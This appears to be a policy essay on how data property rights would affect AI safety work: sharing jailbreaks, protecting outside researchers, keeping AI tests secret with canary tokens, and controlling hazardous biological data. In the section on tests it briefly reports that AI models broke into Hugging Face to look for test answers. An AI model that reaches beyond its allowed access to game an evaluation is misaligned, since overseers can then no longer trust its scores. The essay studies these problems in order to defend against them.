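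Antitrust law is also a concern, because competitors that exchange information about their products may be coordinating what they sell. The Forum has built legal arrangements to avoid this. In 2015 Congress exempted companies from antitrust liability for exchanging signs of cyberattacks, at first for ten years. But a prompt that makes a chatbot give dangerous advice is not obviously a cyberattack. A property right would not solve this problem, and if six leading developers licensed safety data only to each other, regulators would have more reason to look closely.

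Outside researchers also find jailbreaks, but the law gives them little protection. California's whistleblower rules cover only employees. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from the digital-lock law for research on AI's trustworthiness, partly because it thought the main obstacles were the companies' own terms. If developers also owned their models' answers, a researcher who published a large collection of harmful answers could face another legal claim.

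Investigators have to accept the conditions of the company that invites them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave access to METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations. They investigated an 18-day period that began more than a month after OpenAI had noticed irregular activity. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. OpenAI could set these limits without any property right because it controlled access.

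### Tests that models must not see

Universities, non-profits, companies and governments write tests for AI models. A test loses its value once a model has trained on the answers, so its makers have good reason to keep it secret, but people are unlikely to trust scores from a test that no one else can examine. Arrow's problem is especially severe for tests, because a developer that inspects one before paying for it may spoil it.

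FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, shows how ownership can both help and harm. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write 300 of the problems and owns them, and the money made a better test possible. But the arrangement became widely known only in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced a record score, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known of it. OpenAI had the problems and most of the solutions, and had promised not to train on them. Epoch withheld the solutions to 50 problems so that it could check OpenAI's results.

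An exclusive right would look more useful if an independent test maker held it, because the maker could show the test to an evaluator and sue a developer that trained on it. But the maker would have to prove that the developer had done so, and developers disclose far too little about their training data for that. Winning damages would not make the test reliable again either.

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) recommends canary tokens, which are unique strings of characters that a data producer plants in its files. A careful developer can search its training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. If a model can complete the string, it was almost certainly trained on a file that contains it. The method works without any property right, but it fails when somebody copies test questions to another site without the string,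 and it can't stop a developer that ignores the string.

Secrecy is therefore the main protection, and the safest arrangement is for an evaluator to keep the test and question the model remotely. Even then, the developer receives every question, and the evaluator must rely on the developer's promise not to train on them. A newer risk is that models will look for the answers themselves, as those that broke into Hugging Face did. A general duty to publish tests would make them useless. A duty to give tests to a public evaluator would keep the questions hidden, and the evaluator could compare a company's reported scores with its own, making the results easier to trust.

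### Hazardous scientific data

Universities, public health laboratories, companies and scientific journals hold some biological and chemical data that could help people make weapons. Scientists usually want to publish such data because they gain credit and because the same data help others develop vaccines and treatments.

Arrow's argument has some support in this field. In 2007 Indonesia was refusing to send samples of bird flu virus abroad, since foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. GISAID, a database launched the following year, lets contributors keep their rights in the genetic sequences they deposit. Users must identify themselves, credit the contributors and not pass the data on. Scientists later shared more than 15 million coronavirus sequences through it, many of them within days of collection. Keeping their rights seems to have made some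 contributors more willing to share, although the pandemic was also a powerful motive. The arrangement also gave GISAID power over research. In March 2023 it temporarily cut off several scientists who had analysed sequences from a market in Wuhan, accusing them of breaking its terms.

GISAID's rules mainly protect contributors' interests, whereas recent proposals for tiered access restrict data according to how dangerous they are. In October 2025 the journal *Science* published a study, led by Microsoft researchers, of a weakness in the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva, holds the full data and methods, which are not in the paper, and decides how much to release based on who applies and for what purpose. In February 2026 a group of researchers proposed in the same journal to sort biological data into five levels, modelled on the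 safety levels of laboratories. Most data would stay open, but scientists would have to pass checks and work on secure computers to use the small share that poses the greatest risk.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a similar check for AI. Companies selling certain datasets would have to verify their customers' identities and report them to the government, and the largest developers would have to disclose their training data to an outside evaluator.

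An exclusive right could support such a scheme, since a laboratory that owned its data could refuse anyone without clearance and sue a developer that scraped them. As the main safeguard it would work badly:

- Owners have a commercial motive to sell. Wiley already licenses scientific publications to AI developers, and a publisher gains nothing by holding back its few dangerous papers.
- Several laboratories may hold equivalent data, and one careless owner is enough to release them.
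- The right expires, after fifteen years in the EU's case, while the danger may not.
- By making hazardous data more valuable, a right could pay laboratories to produce more of them.

Regulation avoids these weaknesses because it can bind every holder in a country, regardless of who would pay. Since April 2025, for example, the US National Institutes of Health has barred institutions in China and several other countries from its controlled collections of human genetic data. But regulators can misjudge the danger, and checks that take months could delay work on a vaccine. Neither owners nor regulators can recall data that people have already copied, so property rights and regulation both help most with unpublished data.

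### What a safety exception would need

If lawmakers created a new data right anyway, they would need an exception for safety work. An expert whom the Commission's consultants interviewed called the EU's exceptions for research and public security "too limited and too rigid". The research exception lets a scientist extract data but not pass them on, which would rule out sending a jailbreak to the developer whose model it defeats. These limits were a bigger fault than the exceptions being optional, since at least twenty member states adopted the full set.

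A safety exception would have to cover copying and analysing data, and also passing them to people who can act on them, such as developers, evaluators and regulators. It should apply to companies, because they employ many of the people who test frontier models. Contracts should not be able to override it, or developers would remove it through their terms of service. This rule should also cover data that do not qualify for the new right, because the 2015 *Ryanair* ruling left owners of unprotected databases freer to restrict their users by contract.

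Even a generous exception only permits people to use data they can reach. It would not have given METR the missing weeks of OpenAI's logs. Lawmakers would have to require companies to provide access, as the EU's Digital Services Act already does for very large online platforms and search engines. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from these companies. A company worried about its trade secrets can propose another way of giving access, but the regulator decides.

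A safety exception for hazardous scientific data should lift only the owner's property claim and leave biosecurity rules in force, because almost anyone who wanted the data could describe the purpose as safety research.
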